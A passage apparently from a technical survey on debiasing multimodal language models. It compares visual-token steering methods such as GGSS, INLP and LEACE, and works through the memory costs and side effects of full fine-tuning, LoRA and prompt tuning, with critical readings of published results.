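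The projection method also needs a text vector to correct, and LLaVA has none. The words of the question enter the language model as separate tokens and are never compressed into a single query vector. Applying the projection to the image side instead would require another source for the gender direction. Chuang and colleagues find this direction with text prompts, and it also applies to images in CLIP because contrastive training places matching images and texts close together. In a multimodal language model, the projector maps visual tokens into the same space as word vectors, but nothing in the usual training requires the tokens for a picture of a woman to lie near the vector for "woman".

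Berg and colleagues' adversary takes a table of similarity scores as input, with a row for each portrait and a column for each query, but a multimodal language model outputs probabilities for the next token. A researcher could give the adversary the probability of "yes" for a list of questions, but this would cover only those questions, and gender could still affect any adjective or pronoun in a longer answer. The contrastive loss that prevents the vectors from collapsing also has no direct equivalent. Training on ordinary questions and answers could replace it, but this would preserve the model's answers rather than the geometry of its vectors.

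Newer CLIP methods have similar requirements. *Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) looks for attention heads in the vision encoder that push CLIP towards the wrong class when the background or the person's gender is atypical, and replaces each such head's output with its average over a dataset. Finding these heads requires CLIP's text encoder, because the method compares each head's output with the text vector for a class. The method also concentrates on the one summary token that CLIP uses for its final comparison, whereas LLaVA-1.5 passes the 576 patch vectors to its language model.

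Even a perfect correction to the image would leave the language model's own associations in place. Suppose a method removed every trace of gender from the visual tokens of a photograph of a surgeon. The model would still have to choose between "he", "she" and "they" in the caption, and it could base that choice only on what the language model learned from text. The stereotyped pronoun could then become more common. Many counterfactual tests would miss this because they measure the difference between outputs for a man and a woman, and a model that writes "he" for both shows no difference. CLIP doesn't have this problem because it only compares vectors and doesn't generate text.

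### Moving the methods to visual tokens

Sun and colleagues published the most direct test of the older methods in August 2026. They adapted ten debiasers to four multimodal language models and compared them with a new one, geodesic-gated spherical steering (GGSS). All of them change the visual tokens as they leave the projector, without changing the model's weights.

Sun and colleagues designed GGSS to address three obstacles. First, subtracting a direction from a visual token also changes the token's length, which can disturb the layers that process it next. Second, demographic information may be concentrated in a few tokens, such as those covering a face or clothes, in which case correcting every token equally damages the rest. Third, race has more than two values, so a method needs several directions to represent it, while a single male-to-female direction might be enough for binary gender.

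GGSS finds the directions from Chen and colleagues' 480 face-edited photographs, which show eight people in each of six occupations. It leaves out the occupations under test, so the race directions come from 400 photographs and the gender direction from 240. It runs each photograph through the model, averages the visual tokens and scales the average to length one, which places every photograph at a point on a sphere. For the five racial versions of one person, it finds the central point and records the direction and distance from there to each version. It stacks these shifts for all the people in a matrix, and a singular value decomposition gives the directions that account for most of the variation. GGSS keeps one fewer direction than the number of groups, so four for race and one for gender, and writes them as the columns of a matrix *V*.

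When a new picture arrives, GGSS handles each visual token *h* separately. It records the token's length *r* and scales the token to length one, giving *ĥ*. It then expresses the position of *ĥ* relative to the central point *μ* of all the discovery pictures as a vector *t*, and removes the part of *t* that lies along the bias directions:

$$t_{\text{clean}} = (I - VV^{\top})\,t$$

This is the same projection that Chuang and colleagues use. The columns of *V* have length one and are at right angles, so *V*ᵀ*V* is the identity matrix and the inverse in their formula disappears. Mapping *t*_clean back to the sphere gives a target direction *q*. GGSS rotates the token towards *q* along the surface of the sphere and restores its original length:

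$$h_{\text{new}} = r\left[\frac{\sin((1-\beta)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,\hat{h} + \frac{\sin(\beta\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,q\right], \qquad \beta = \alpha g$$

*θ* is the angle between *ĥ* and *q*. The token stays where it is at *β* = 0, reaches the target at *β* = 1, and continues past it above 1. Rotation preserves the token's length, while subtraction shortens it. For example, if a token is (6, 8) and its first coordinate encodes gender, subtracting the gender part leaves (0, 8), which is a fifth shorter, while rotating it all the way to the target gives (0, 10).

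The user chooses the overall strength *α*, and the gate *g* adjusts it for each token. It depends on how large the token's bias component is compared with the median *b* and standard deviation *σ* of the discovery pictures:

$$g = 0.3 + \frac{0.7}{1+e^{-5z}}, \qquad z = \frac{\|V^{\top}t\| - b}{\sigma}$$

A token at the median gets a gate of 0.65. The gate is almost 1 for a token one standard deviation above the median and about 0.30 for a token one standard deviation below.

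### Ten older methods against GGSS

The ten competitors are versions of four older techniques. INLP, or iterative null-space projection, comes from research on word vectors. It trains a linear classifier to predict race, projects out the directions that the classifier relies on, and repeats this until a new classifier does no better than chance or it has completed ten rounds. LEACE, another method for erasing a concept from vectors, reaches its answer in one calculation:

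$$P(x) = x - W^{-1}UU^{\top}W(x-\mu)$$

In this formula, *μ* is the average vector. *W* rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated, and *U* contains the directions most strongly related to the race labels after this rescaling. LEACE removes everything a linear classifier could use to predict race from the vectors it was fitted to, while changing those vectors as little as possible on average. But Sun and colleagues fitted it to one averaged vector per picture and applied it to individual tokens, so the guarantee does not cover them.

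The mean-difference method first predicts the race of the person in the picture, then subtracts from every token the difference between that group's average vector and the average for everyone. BendVLM retrieves the ten most similar reference pictures for each race and shifts the image's representation until it is equally close to the average of each set. Most of these methods have both an ordinary (flat) version and a spherical version, which preserves token length.

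Three tests measured bias. In the first, the model answers a multiple-choice question about a person's salary or education, and the score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between its answers for different races. In the second, the model is shown two versions of the same person and picks the one with the higher income. In the third, the model names the person's occupation in one word, and the score compares how often it answers "nurse" for men and for women. Each method was tested on each model at five strengths, and the strength with the lowest average bias was kept. The table gives the average change from the original model, where −100% would mean no measured bias.

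| Method | Pixtral-12B | LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, flat | −35% | −37% | −50% | −31% |
| INLP, spherical | −31% | −86% | −78% | −49% |
| Mean difference, SVM classifier, flat | +1% | −45% | −29% | −23% |
| Mean difference, SVM classifier, spherical | −10% | −32% | −25% | 0% |
| Mean difference, logistic classifier, flat | +1% | −32% | −27% | −22% |
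| Mean difference, logistic classifier, spherical | −1% | −13% | −11% | 0% |
| BendVLM, flat | −37% | −32% | −30% | −25% |
| BendVLM, spherical | +45% | unusable answers | −51% | −44% |
| LEACE, spherical | −71% | −45% | −52% | −26% |
| LEACE with the GGSS gate and rotation | −72% | −84% | −67% | −31% |
| GGSS | −55% | −90% | −80% | −60% |

According to the paper's abstract, GGSS has the lowest average bias on all four models, but both versions of LEACE reduced bias more on Pixtral. They did so without damaging the model, since its accuracy on the general benchmark MMStar fell by less than one point. Consistency is a stronger argument for GGSS, because its smallest bias reduction was 55%, compared with 31% for both spherical INLP and the gated version of LEACE.

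The raw GGSS scores show what these percentages mean. The last column gives the *p*-value from a permutation test comparing GGSS with the original model across the bias tests.

| Model | Salary and education, by race (divergence × 1,000) | Higher income, by race | Nurse or doctor, gender gap | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 25.75 → 16.85 | 0.243 → 0.096 | 0.425 → 0.125 | < 0.0001 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | 8.70 → 1.36 | 0 → 0 | 0.600 → 0.025 | 0.068 |
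| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 26.87 → 8.48 | 0 → 0 | 0.625 → 0.050 | 0.007 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 14.65 → 5.10 | 0.368 → 0.154 | 0.400 → 0.175 | 0.002 |

The reduction is significant on three of the four models, and on the Vicuna model the nurse-or-doctor result is significant by itself. The significance tests compare GGSS with no steering, so they can't show whether its leads of 4 and 2 points over spherical INLP on the two LLaVA models are more than chance. The averages for those models also cover only two comparisons, because both models scored zero on the income comparison before steering.

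The reductions are probably smaller on new data, because the table reports results at the strength that worked best on the same test items. When the team chose the strength on half of the people and measured bias on the other half, GGSS reduced bias every time. The reductions were 27% and 34% on Pixtral, about 50% on the Vicuna model, and 34% and 41% on Qwen3-VL. Only the Mistral model stayed near its headline figure, at 78% and 94%.

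The damage to general ability was less widespread than the paper's introduction might suggest. Spherical INLP lowered Pixtral's MMStar accuracy by 6.1 points when it targeted race (*p* < 0.0001), and flat BendVLM lowered it by 8.5 points when it targeted gender. Spherical BendVLM left Pixtral almost unable to answer MMStar questions and had a similar effect on the Vicuna model. Sun and colleagues think this probably reflects the difficulty of adapting a CLIP method rather than a flaw in the original. Most of the other combinations changed MMStar accuracy by less than a point, and GGSS stayed within 0.6 points of the original accuracy in all eight runs.

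### How well the three obstacles hold up

The team's follow-up experiments only partly support their explanation. To test how much vector length matters, they compared flat and spherical steering with everything else equal. On Pixtral, the spherical version was clearly better with or without the gate (*p* = 0.015 and 0.031), and both flat versions lost 6.3 points on MMStar. On the three smaller models, the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.30 to 0.81). They conclude that geometry matters more as models grow, but the only larger model in this comparison was Pixtral, which has 12 billion parameters and also differs from the others in architecture and training.

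The evidence that bias sits in a few tokens is weaker. On Qwen3-VL, the gate was above 0.9 for 72% of tokens and below 0.4 for only 14%, so GGSS steers most tokens strongly. Removing the gate and projecting every token equally changed the average reduction in bias from 55% to 57% on Pixtral, from 80% to 75% on the Mistral model and from 60% to 53% on Qwen3-VL, and left it at 90% on the Vicuna model. The gate therefore helped by at most seven points, which does not rule out the team's account but suggests that uniform correction is less harmful than they expected.

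The published result may also partly reflect a lucky choice of gate settings. The team tried twelve combinations on Qwen3-VL's salary question, where the original divergence was 14.65. The published combination reduced it to 2.41, and the other eleven reduced it to between 4.07 and 10.97. The method therefore does not need one exact setting to reduce bias, but its best result depends on one.

They did not vary the number of directions, so they did not test how much it matters to represent race with more than one. INLP and LEACE can also remove several directions, so this obstacle does not distinguish them from GGSS.

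### What happened to the recognition of race and gender

Strong steering impairs recognition of gender as well as race. Sun and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL to name the perceived race or gender of people in the test pictures while they steered that attribute.

| Steering strength *α* | Race recognised | Racial divergence × 1,000 | Gender recognised | Nurse-or-doctor gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 80.0% | 14.65 | 97.5% | 0.400 |
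| 0.5 | 76.2% | 6.54 | 96.3% | 0.375 |
| 1.5 (used for the main results) | 20.0% | 5.10 | 42.5% | 0.175 |

For race, the milder setting looks much better. It achieves most of the reduction and lowers recognition by less than four points, whereas at full strength the model identifies race correctly one time in five, the same as guessing among five categories. For gender, no published setting offers such a compromise. The milder one barely changes the gap, and the stronger one narrows it but lowers gender recognition below the 50% expected from guessing.

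It is therefore doubtful that GGSS stopped Qwen3-VL from using gender to judge occupation while preserving its ability to recognize gender. The results fit the simpler explanation that the model could no longer recognize gender well enough to use it. The nurse-or-doctor score does not distinguish between these explanations.

Steering one attribute mostly preserved recognition of the other. Steering gender left race recognition unchanged or slightly higher in all four models. Steering race preserved gender recognition in three models but reduced it from 93.8% to 81.2% in LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B. The paper describes recognition of the other attribute as intact in all four models, which overstates the result given this 12.6-point drop.

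### Methods meant to work across tasks

Jung and colleagues present SFID (selective feature imputation for debiasing) as a unified method for classification, image search, captioning and image generation. If older methods like this already worked for any kind of vision-language model, there would be less need for methods like GGSS. They train a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to predict gender from a frozen model's vectors, and pick the 50 coordinates that matter most to its predictions. To address the fixed-width problem in CLIP-clip, they replace these coordinates instead of deleting them. Each one is set to its average value among people whose gender the random forest could not predict with confidence.

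Classification accuracy depends on the replacement values. In XVLM, which matches images and texts much as CLIP does, filling the 50 coordinates with random noise cut accuracy from 55.7% to 42.9%, while SFID's values cut it only to 53.7%. In image search with CLIP, SFID reduced skew from 0.172 to 0.074 and hardly affected retrieval.

Captioning is the test most relevant to multimodal language models, and SFID's gains there were very small. The team tested two captioning models, CLIP-CAP and BLIP, and scored them on a combination of overall gender errors and the difference in errors between men and women, where lower is better. SFID changed CLIP-CAP's score from 3.24 to 3.12 and BLIP's from 2.26 to 1.88. The margins of error were between 1.3 and 1.8, so neither change is distinguishable from chance. CLIP-clip with the removed features set to zero scored 4.34 and 2.59, worse than no debiasing,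 though again within the margins. SFID also lowered caption quality somewhat. CLIP-CAP's score on METEOR, a measure of overlap with human captions, fell from 34.6 to 32.1.

CLIP-CAP is also an easier case than LLaVA because it keeps the single image vector that CLIP methods require, which it passes to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The error score counts a gender-neutral caption as correct. One of the paper's examples changes "A woman in a wetsuit surfing on a wave" to "A person on a surfboard in the water". This avoids a possible mistake about gender, but a blind user loses a correct detail.

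Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*, go further and say that their method plugs easily into any vision-language model. They argue that earlier projection methods remove too much by projecting out the vectors of whole prompts. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the prompts "a male doctor" and "a female doctor" have the vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8). Together these span the plane, so projecting out both would leave nothing, not even "doctor". Their difference, (1.2, 0), contains only gender, so Lian and colleagues project out such differences instead.

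They also stop before removing gender completely. Write *e*∥ for the length of the vector's gender part and *e*⊥ for the length of the rest. They keep a gender part of length

$$\alpha^* = \frac{E - e_\perp\sqrt{E^2 - e_\parallel^2}}{E^2 + e_\perp^2}, \qquad E = e_\parallel + \frac{1-e_\perp}{e_\parallel}$$

At this point, the remaining gender part and the distortion of the vector are the same fraction of their maximum values. For the query (0.28, 0.96), *α*\* is 0.108 and the new vector is (0.108, 0.994). This leaves 39% of the gender part and causes 39% of the distortion of a full projection.

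The compromise works well in CLIP. On an image-search test with one of the larger CLIP models, MaxSkew (multiplied by 100) fell from 20.3 to 11.8, while the share of captions with the right photograph in the top five fell only from 91.0% to 90.4%. Chuang and colleagues' basic projection gave 14.1 and 84.4%. But the experiments cover only classification, image search and image generation, the last using just a text encoder. None involves a model that writes text, so they provide no evidence about models such as LLaVA, and Lian and colleagues leave image and text decoders to future work. Their guarantee limits how much a cosine similarity can change, but a multimodal language model does not choose its words by cosine similarity between an image and a caption.

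### Vision or language?

All the methods tested on visual tokens leave the language model unchanged, which makes sense only if much of the bias enters through the image. Kavuri, Karanam and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Freeze and Reveal*. From a dataset of captioned celebrity faces, they selected examples that go against gender stereotypes. They trained the vision part of a model, the text part, or both on these examples and froze everything else. They concluded that the part whose training reduced bias more had been more biased.

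They applied this to CLIP and to PaliGemma 2, a multimodal language model from Google, and measured how accurately each identified the gender of people in work settings. The table gives the results for pictures that show only one person. The gap is the difference in accuracy between men and women.

| Part trained | CLIP accuracy | CLIP gap | PaliGemma 2 accuracy | PaliGemma 2 gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
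| None | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| Vision only | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Text only | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

CLIP and PaliGemma 2 respond very differently to training the same parts. In CLIP, training the vision part closes the gender gap, while training the text part hardly helps. In PaliGemma 2, training the text part gives nearly perfect accuracy for both genders. Training the vision part also almost closes the gap, but only because accuracy falls below 50% for both men and women. When the picture shows two people, the gap in PaliGemma 2 falls from 0.45 to 0.07 after text training and to 0.18 after vision training, which again lowers accuracy.

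Kavuri and colleagues conclude that PaliGemma 2's bias lies mostly in its language model. This is plausible, but the experiment allows other explanations. They note that the language model has 2.5 billion parameters and the vision encoder only 0.5 billion, so the language model may have responded better to training simply because it has more capacity to learn. The training captions also indicate the person's gender through words such as "he" and "she", so the model may have learned to answer gender questions better in general. The improvement in accuracy from 0.63 to 0.99 looks more like learning a task than unlearning a stereotype. Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. For example, it reports a gap of 0.30 for the original CLIP on pictures of two people, but the listed accuracies of 0.41 and 0.65 differ by 0.24.

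The study shows that a debiasing method that works in CLIP's vision encoder can fail in a multimodal language model. PaliGemma 2's vision-only result also points to a risk of training only part of a model, since the frozen language model had to work with visual tokens that no longer matched those it had learned to interpret.

### Which ideas transfer

Linear projection transfers best. INLP and LEACE need only labelled vectors, so neither depends on CLIP's design, and every version of them reduced average bias by at least 26% on each of Sun and colleagues' four models. The directions they remove must now come from pictures of people, ideally counterfactual ones, because text prompts no longer supply them. Practitioners also have to choose the projection strength for each model and attribute while checking what the model can still recognise. Keeping vectors at their original length is a sensible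 precaution, which made a large difference in one model and little in the other three. Lian and colleagues' idea of stopping before full removal also seems worth testing, because Qwen3-VL kept much of its race recognition at the milder setting.

Deleting biased coordinates does not work. Replacing them with neutral values is technically possible because the vectors keep their width, but the captioning results give little reason to choose it.

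Learned prompt vectors have a close counterpart in prompt tuning, which places trained vectors in front of a frozen language model's input. But the contrastive loss and the adversary that takes similarity scores as input cannot be reused. Their replacements would have to use the model's answers and prevent new shortcuts, such as refusing every question about people or giving everyone the same reply.

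Corrections applied only up to the projector cannot change the language model's learned associations, which influence its answers when the image doesn't contain the answer. Changing those associations requires intervening in the language model itself, either by applying similar projections to its internal activations or by training it further.

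## What does full fine-tuning cost, and what do cheaper updates give up?

Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the language model, so it can change learned associations that corrections to visual tokens don't affect. It also needs several times as much memory as running the model and can damage abilities unrelated to bias. LoRA and prompt tuning train far fewer parameters and need much less memory. But in the main comparison of these methods on multimodal language models, prompt tuning did the most damage even though it trained the fewest parameters.

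### The memory bill for full fine-tuning

A 16-bit number takes up two bytes, so the 6.74 billion weights of LLaVA-1.5-7B's language model occupy about 13.5 GB when the model is only answering questions. Training takes much more. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, count the bytes for a common setup: the optimiser Adam with mixed precision, which does most of its arithmetic in 16 bits. Each trained weight needs

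- 2 bytes for the weight itself,
- 2 bytes for its gradient, which shows how changing the weight would change the error,
- 4 bytes for a 32-bit copy of the weight, because many updates are too small to register in 16 bits, and
- 8 bytes for two running averages that Adam keeps, one of the gradient and one of its square.

That makes 16 bytes per weight, or 108 GB for the whole language model. An Nvidia H100, a standard GPU for this work, has 80 GB of memory.

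The 108 GB leaves out activations, the intermediate results stored during the forward pass and used again to calculate gradients. The memory they need grows with the number of examples processed at once and the length of each example, and in LLaVA-1.5 every image adds 576 tokens. In an example from Rajbhandari and colleagues, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters needs 24 GB by the count above and another 60 GB for the activations of 32 texts of about 1,000 tokens each. Recomputing most activations instead of storing them cuts the 60 GB to 8 GB but takes about a third more computation.

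Full fine-tuning is possible on ordinary research hardware if the model is split across several GPUs. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) calculate that a 7-billion-parameter model split across eight GPUs needs 14 GB on each, not counting activations. A 70-billion-parameter model needs 140 GB on each, which is more than an 80 GB card can hold. This probably helps explain why most debiasing experiments use models of 3 to 13 billion parameters.

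### LoRA

LoRA leaves the original weights frozen and learns a small correction to each matrix. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the corrected layer as

$$h = Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$$

where *x* is the layer's input, *W* is the frozen matrix with *d* rows and *k* columns, and *α* is a constant that scales the correction. *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, and *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns. The correction first compresses the input to *r* numbers and then expands them to the full output width. The rank *r* therefore limits how many independent directions the correction can use. *B* starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly as before until training begins.

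A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix contains 16.8 million numbers. At rank 128, *A* and *B* together contain 128 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 1.05 million, about 6% as many. The table extends this count to a model with Llama-7B's dimensions, assuming that LoRA adapts every linear layer inside the transformer blocks and nothing else.

| Part | Original weights | LoRA numbers at rank 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 attention matrices, 4,096 × 4,096 | 67.1 million | 4.2 million |
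| 3 feed-forward matrices, 4,096 × 11,008 | 135.3 million | 5.8 million |
| One block | 202.4 million | 10.0 million |
| All 32 blocks | 6,476 million | 319.8 million |

The 320 million trainable parameters equal 4.7% of the language model's 6.74 billion. Only these need the full 16 bytes each, or 5.1 GB in total. The frozen weights add 13.5 GB, bringing memory use to 18.6 GB, again before activations. Rank 128 is high for LoRA. Rank 16 reduces the trainable parameters to 40 million and their memory to 0.6 GB, but total memory only drops to 14.1 GB because the frozen weights still take 13.5 GB.

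LoRA saves less memory in practice than these figures suggest, because it still has to store activations. On eight H100s, Biderman and colleagues found that it reduced peak memory by about 40% with small batches and about 15% with large ones. Reports on speed conflict. Hu and colleagues trained GPT-3 about 25% faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, while Biderman and colleagues found LoRA about 15% slower, though they used a software library they had not optimised. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide based on work by Thinking Machines Lab, puts LoRA's compute at about 67% of full fine-tuning's. This is roughly as expected, because LoRA skips computing gradients for the frozen weights, which takes about a third of the arithmetic in full fine-tuning.

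### Prompt tuning

Prompt tuning changes none of the model's weights. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, place a few trainable vectors in front of the embedded input and adjust them by gradient descent. The vectors have the same width as word vectors but need not correspond to any word. Twenty vectors of width 4,096 contain 81,920 numbers, which take 1.3 MB at 16 bytes per number, compared with 13.5 GB for the frozen weights. Prompt tuning still needs memory for activations, because gradients must be computed back through every layer to reach the input.

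Lester and colleagues found that training even one such vector gave strong results on language-understanding tasks in an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5. With 100 vectors, the model matched full fine-tuning.

### Storing and switching

A developer may want a different version of a model for each country, customer or type of bias. Each fully fine-tuned copy of a 6.7-billion-parameter model takes 13.5 GB on disk. At 16-bit precision, a rank-128 adapter takes 0.64 GB and a 20-vector prompt takes 164 KB, and all versions share one copy of the original model. Ten fully tuned versions would need 135 GB, while ten adapters and the shared model would need about 20 GB.

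LoRA doesn't have to slow down the finished model. A developer can add *BA* to *W* once and run the result like any other model, then subtract *BA* to get the original back. But after merging, all requests in a batch must use the same adapter. Keeping *A* and *B* separate allows different adapters in one batch but adds some computation. Prompt tuning handles mixed batches easily because the trained vectors are part of each input.

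Switching could also limit the side effects of debiasing. If an application used an adapter only for questions that invite judgements about people, the adapter would not affect the model's performance on charts or street signs. But the application would need to recognise those questions reliably, which could be hard because some requests, such as describing a family photograph, mix judgements about people with ordinary description.

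### Five methods on five models

*Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)*, the 22-model audit, also tested debiasing on InternVL2-8B, MobileVLM-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and two 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.6, one built on Vicuna and one on Mistral. The researchers trained the models on half of the traits, skills and occupations and tested them on the other half, with different question wordings and pictures in training and testing. A lower bias score therefore can't come from memorising the test questions, although both halves used the same format, with "yes", "no" and "unsure" as lettered options.

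Full fine-tuning, LoRA and prompt tuning all minimised the same loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = |p(\text{yes}) - 0.5| + |p(\text{no}) - 0.5|$$

If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.1, the loss is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. It reaches zero only when each has 0.5, which leaves no probability for "unsure". The team did not train towards "unsure" because models often gave it little probability already. They also worried that simply lowering "yes" and "no" would teach models to ignore the answer format. The loss reduces bias by pulling the answers about everyone to the same point, without comparing men with women. It has no term that protects other abilities, so the target itself may account for some of the drop in capability.

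Full fine-tuning updated the language model's transformer blocks but not its word embeddings or output layer, which hold about 4% of the weights in a Llama-7B-shaped model. LoRA used rank 128 on all linear layers in those blocks. Prompt tuning inserted 20 vectors just after the start-of-input token, before the image. All three methods used plain stochastic gradient descent, which doesn't store Adam's two running averages. With the same mixed precision, a 6.74-billion-parameter language model would need about 54 GB for full fine-tuning and 16 GB for LoRA, so LoRA would cut memory by a factor of 3.4, compared with 5.8 under Adam.

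Pruning removes parts of the network instead of training them. The team estimated the importance of each weight *w* from how strongly the loss responds to it:

$$I(w) = \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}\,w\right|$$

They calculated the importance of each attention head and feed-forward channel twice, once with the bias loss and once with the error on MME, a general benchmark of yes-or-no questions about images. They then subtracted the bias importance from the MME importance and removed the heads and channels with the lowest scores, since these matter a lot for the bias questions and little for MME.

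The fifth method only added a written instruction to each prompt, such as "People should not be judged on the basis of their race ...".

In the table, the bias columns show the share of test items with a statistically significant gender difference, averaged over the five models. The capability columns show the original score in the first row and the relative change from that score in the other rows. MMBench and SEED-Bench-2 test general visual understanding, and MMMU has college-level questions.

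| Method | Traits | Skills | Occupations | MMBench | SEED-Bench-2 | MME | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1,774 | 0.26 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.29 | −24% | −14% | −17% | +23% |
| LoRA | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.38 | −10% | −5% | −14% | +2% |
| Prompt tuning | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.15 | −59% | −22% | −57% | −2% |
| Pruning 10% | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.33 | −35% | −19% | −17% | −32% |
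| Pruning 20% | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.47 | −44% | −28% | −28% | −35% |
| Pruning 30% | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.35 | −54% | −41% | −42% | −48% |
| Pruning 40% | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.24 | −69% | −50% | −48% | −43% |
| Pruning 50% | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.31 | −92% | −73% | −51% | −58% |
| Instructions | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.41 | −11% | −4% | −3% | −11% |

The team recommends full fine-tuning for stronger debiasing and LoRA as the more cautious option. LoRA achieved 87% of full fine-tuning's bias reduction on skills, but only 67% on occupations and 62% on traits. Its performance loss was 40% of full fine-tuning's on MMBench and about a third on SEED-Bench-2, but 80% on MME. The samples are small, with ten test traits for each of five models, so the trait scores of 0.38 and 0.56 mean 19 and 28 biased traits out of 50. The table has no margins of error.

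Pruning looks like the worst option. Even the mildest setting lowered the MMBench score more than full fine-tuning did, and it removed less bias. Bias also rose and fell erratically as the team pruned more. One likely reason is that the importance formula takes an absolute value, so it captures whether a weight matters for the bias loss but not whether removing it would raise or lower that loss. MME is also a favorable test for pruning because the team used it to decide which parts to keep.

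### Two results that look wrong

The rise on MMMU under full fine-tuning is large in relative terms, but the original score was no better than guessing. MMMU's development set has 150 questions, so five models give 750 answers. The published scores of 25.6% before debiasing and 31.5% afterwards correspond to 192 and 236 correct answers. A gain of 44 answers is somewhat more than chance alone would usually produce, but training on "Is this person honest?" is unlikely to have taught the models college-level knowledge. They may have become better at answering with a single letter, the format used in the debiasing questions, though the paper doesn't examine this.

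Fine-tuning increased the bias score of LLaVA-1.5-13B, and full fine-tuning increased it more than LoRA did. The model started as the least biased of the five models, and the team suggests that the training was too aggressive for it. InternVL2-8B, the most biased and most capable of the five, responded best. Its bias score fell by half on traits and almost to zero on skills and occupations.

The way the score works could also explain the result for LLaVA-1.5-13B. Suppose that before training the average probability of "yes" differs by 0.03 between men and women, with a standard deviation of 0.2 across pictures. With 500 pictures of each gender, the *t*-statistic is 2.4 and the item counts as unbiased. Training then pulls all the answers towards 0.5, which halves the difference to 0.015 and shrinks the standard deviation to 0.05. The *t*-statistic rises to 4.7 and the item now counts as biased,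 even though the difference has halved. Because the score doesn't measure the size of a difference, it can't show whether this happened.

The experiment has other gaps that matter when using its ranking. The models recognised gender over 94% of the time before debiasing, but the published figures don't cover the debiased models. The experiment didn't test race. It also didn't test free text, so a model that spreads its probability evenly over the lettered options might still write stereotyped captions. The largest of the five language models has 13 billion parameters. Full fine-tuning with Adam would need about 208 GB of memory for that model and about 550 GB for the 34-billion-parameter model in the same audit.

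### Why the smallest update did the most damage

Prompt tuning reduced the MME score from 1,774 to 762. MME has two questions about each image, one whose answer is "yes" and one whose answer is "no", with extra credit for getting both right. Random guessing scores about 1,050 out of 2,800, and giving the same answer every time scores 700. The prompt-tuned models therefore did worse than guessing on average, so some of them must have given almost every question the same answer or failed to give a usable answer.

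Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, offer a mathematical reason why this kind of update might be so blunt. An attention layer builds its output by taking a weighted average of information from the tokens in the input. Suppose that the layer's original output at some position is *t*, and that a trained vector *s* at the front of the input attracts a fraction *a* of the attention. The new output is

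$$t_{\text{new}} = a\,W_V s + (1-a)\,t$$

where *W*ᵥ is the layer's frozen value matrix. If the layer originally gave 60% of its attention to a face and 40% to a word in the question, and the trained vector takes half, they get 30% and 20%. The ratio between them remains 3 to 2. The trained vector can drown out the picture and push the output in a fixed direction, but it can't make this layer look less at the face and more at the question.

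Petrov and colleagues show the consequence in a small transformer that had learned to sort numbers in ascending order. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order. But prefix tuning, a stronger relative of prompt tuning that adds trained vectors at every layer, could not, because the model kept attending to the small numbers first. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) also conclude, from a Bayesian analysis, that there are target tasks no prompt can achieve and that require changing the weights.

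LoRA's correction *BAx* depends on the layer's input, so it can be large for one kind of question and close to zero for another. LoRA can therefore change answers about personality while leaving other answers mostly alone, though nothing in the loss requires this. The 20 prompt vectors, by contrast, come before every question, including those in MMBench and MME. The formula is exact only for a single layer whose other inputs stay the same, but over dozens of layers the effects compound and can depend on the content. The 22-model audit didn't measure where attention went, so this account of its result is plausible but untested.

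The training settings are a simpler explanation for part of the gap. Prompt tuning used a learning rate of 0.001, while LoRA and full fine-tuning both used 0.0001. Using the same rate for both probably made LoRA look gentler than it would be at its best setting. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* found that LoRA's best learning rate was around ten times that of full fine-tuning, and Biderman and colleagues say it is crucial to tune the learning rate separately for each method. Plain gradient descent may have held LoRA back further. Because *B* starts at zero, *A* receives no gradient on the first step and very small ones soon after. Adam would compensate by rescaling these small gradients, but plain gradient descent does not.

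A fairer comparison would train each method at several strengths and measure how much capability it loses for the same reduction in bias. Prompt tuning removed more bias than LoRA or full fine-tuning but also lowered MMBench and MME scores more than either, so its results partly reflect how far training pushed it. Pruning lost a great deal of capability for a modest reduction in bias, so losing more capability does not always mean removing more bias.

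The number of trained parameters is a poor guide to side effects. The written instructions involved no training, yet they lowered the models' MMBench scores by 11%, slightly more than LoRA did with hundreds of millions of trained parameters. Side effects depend on how far an update moves the model's internal vectors and on which inputs. Parameter count limits the form of a LoRA correction but not its size. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard, 2024) studies a simplified attention model and finds that forgetting sets in when the size of the correction or the depth of the network passes a threshold.

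### How much LoRA protects against forgetting

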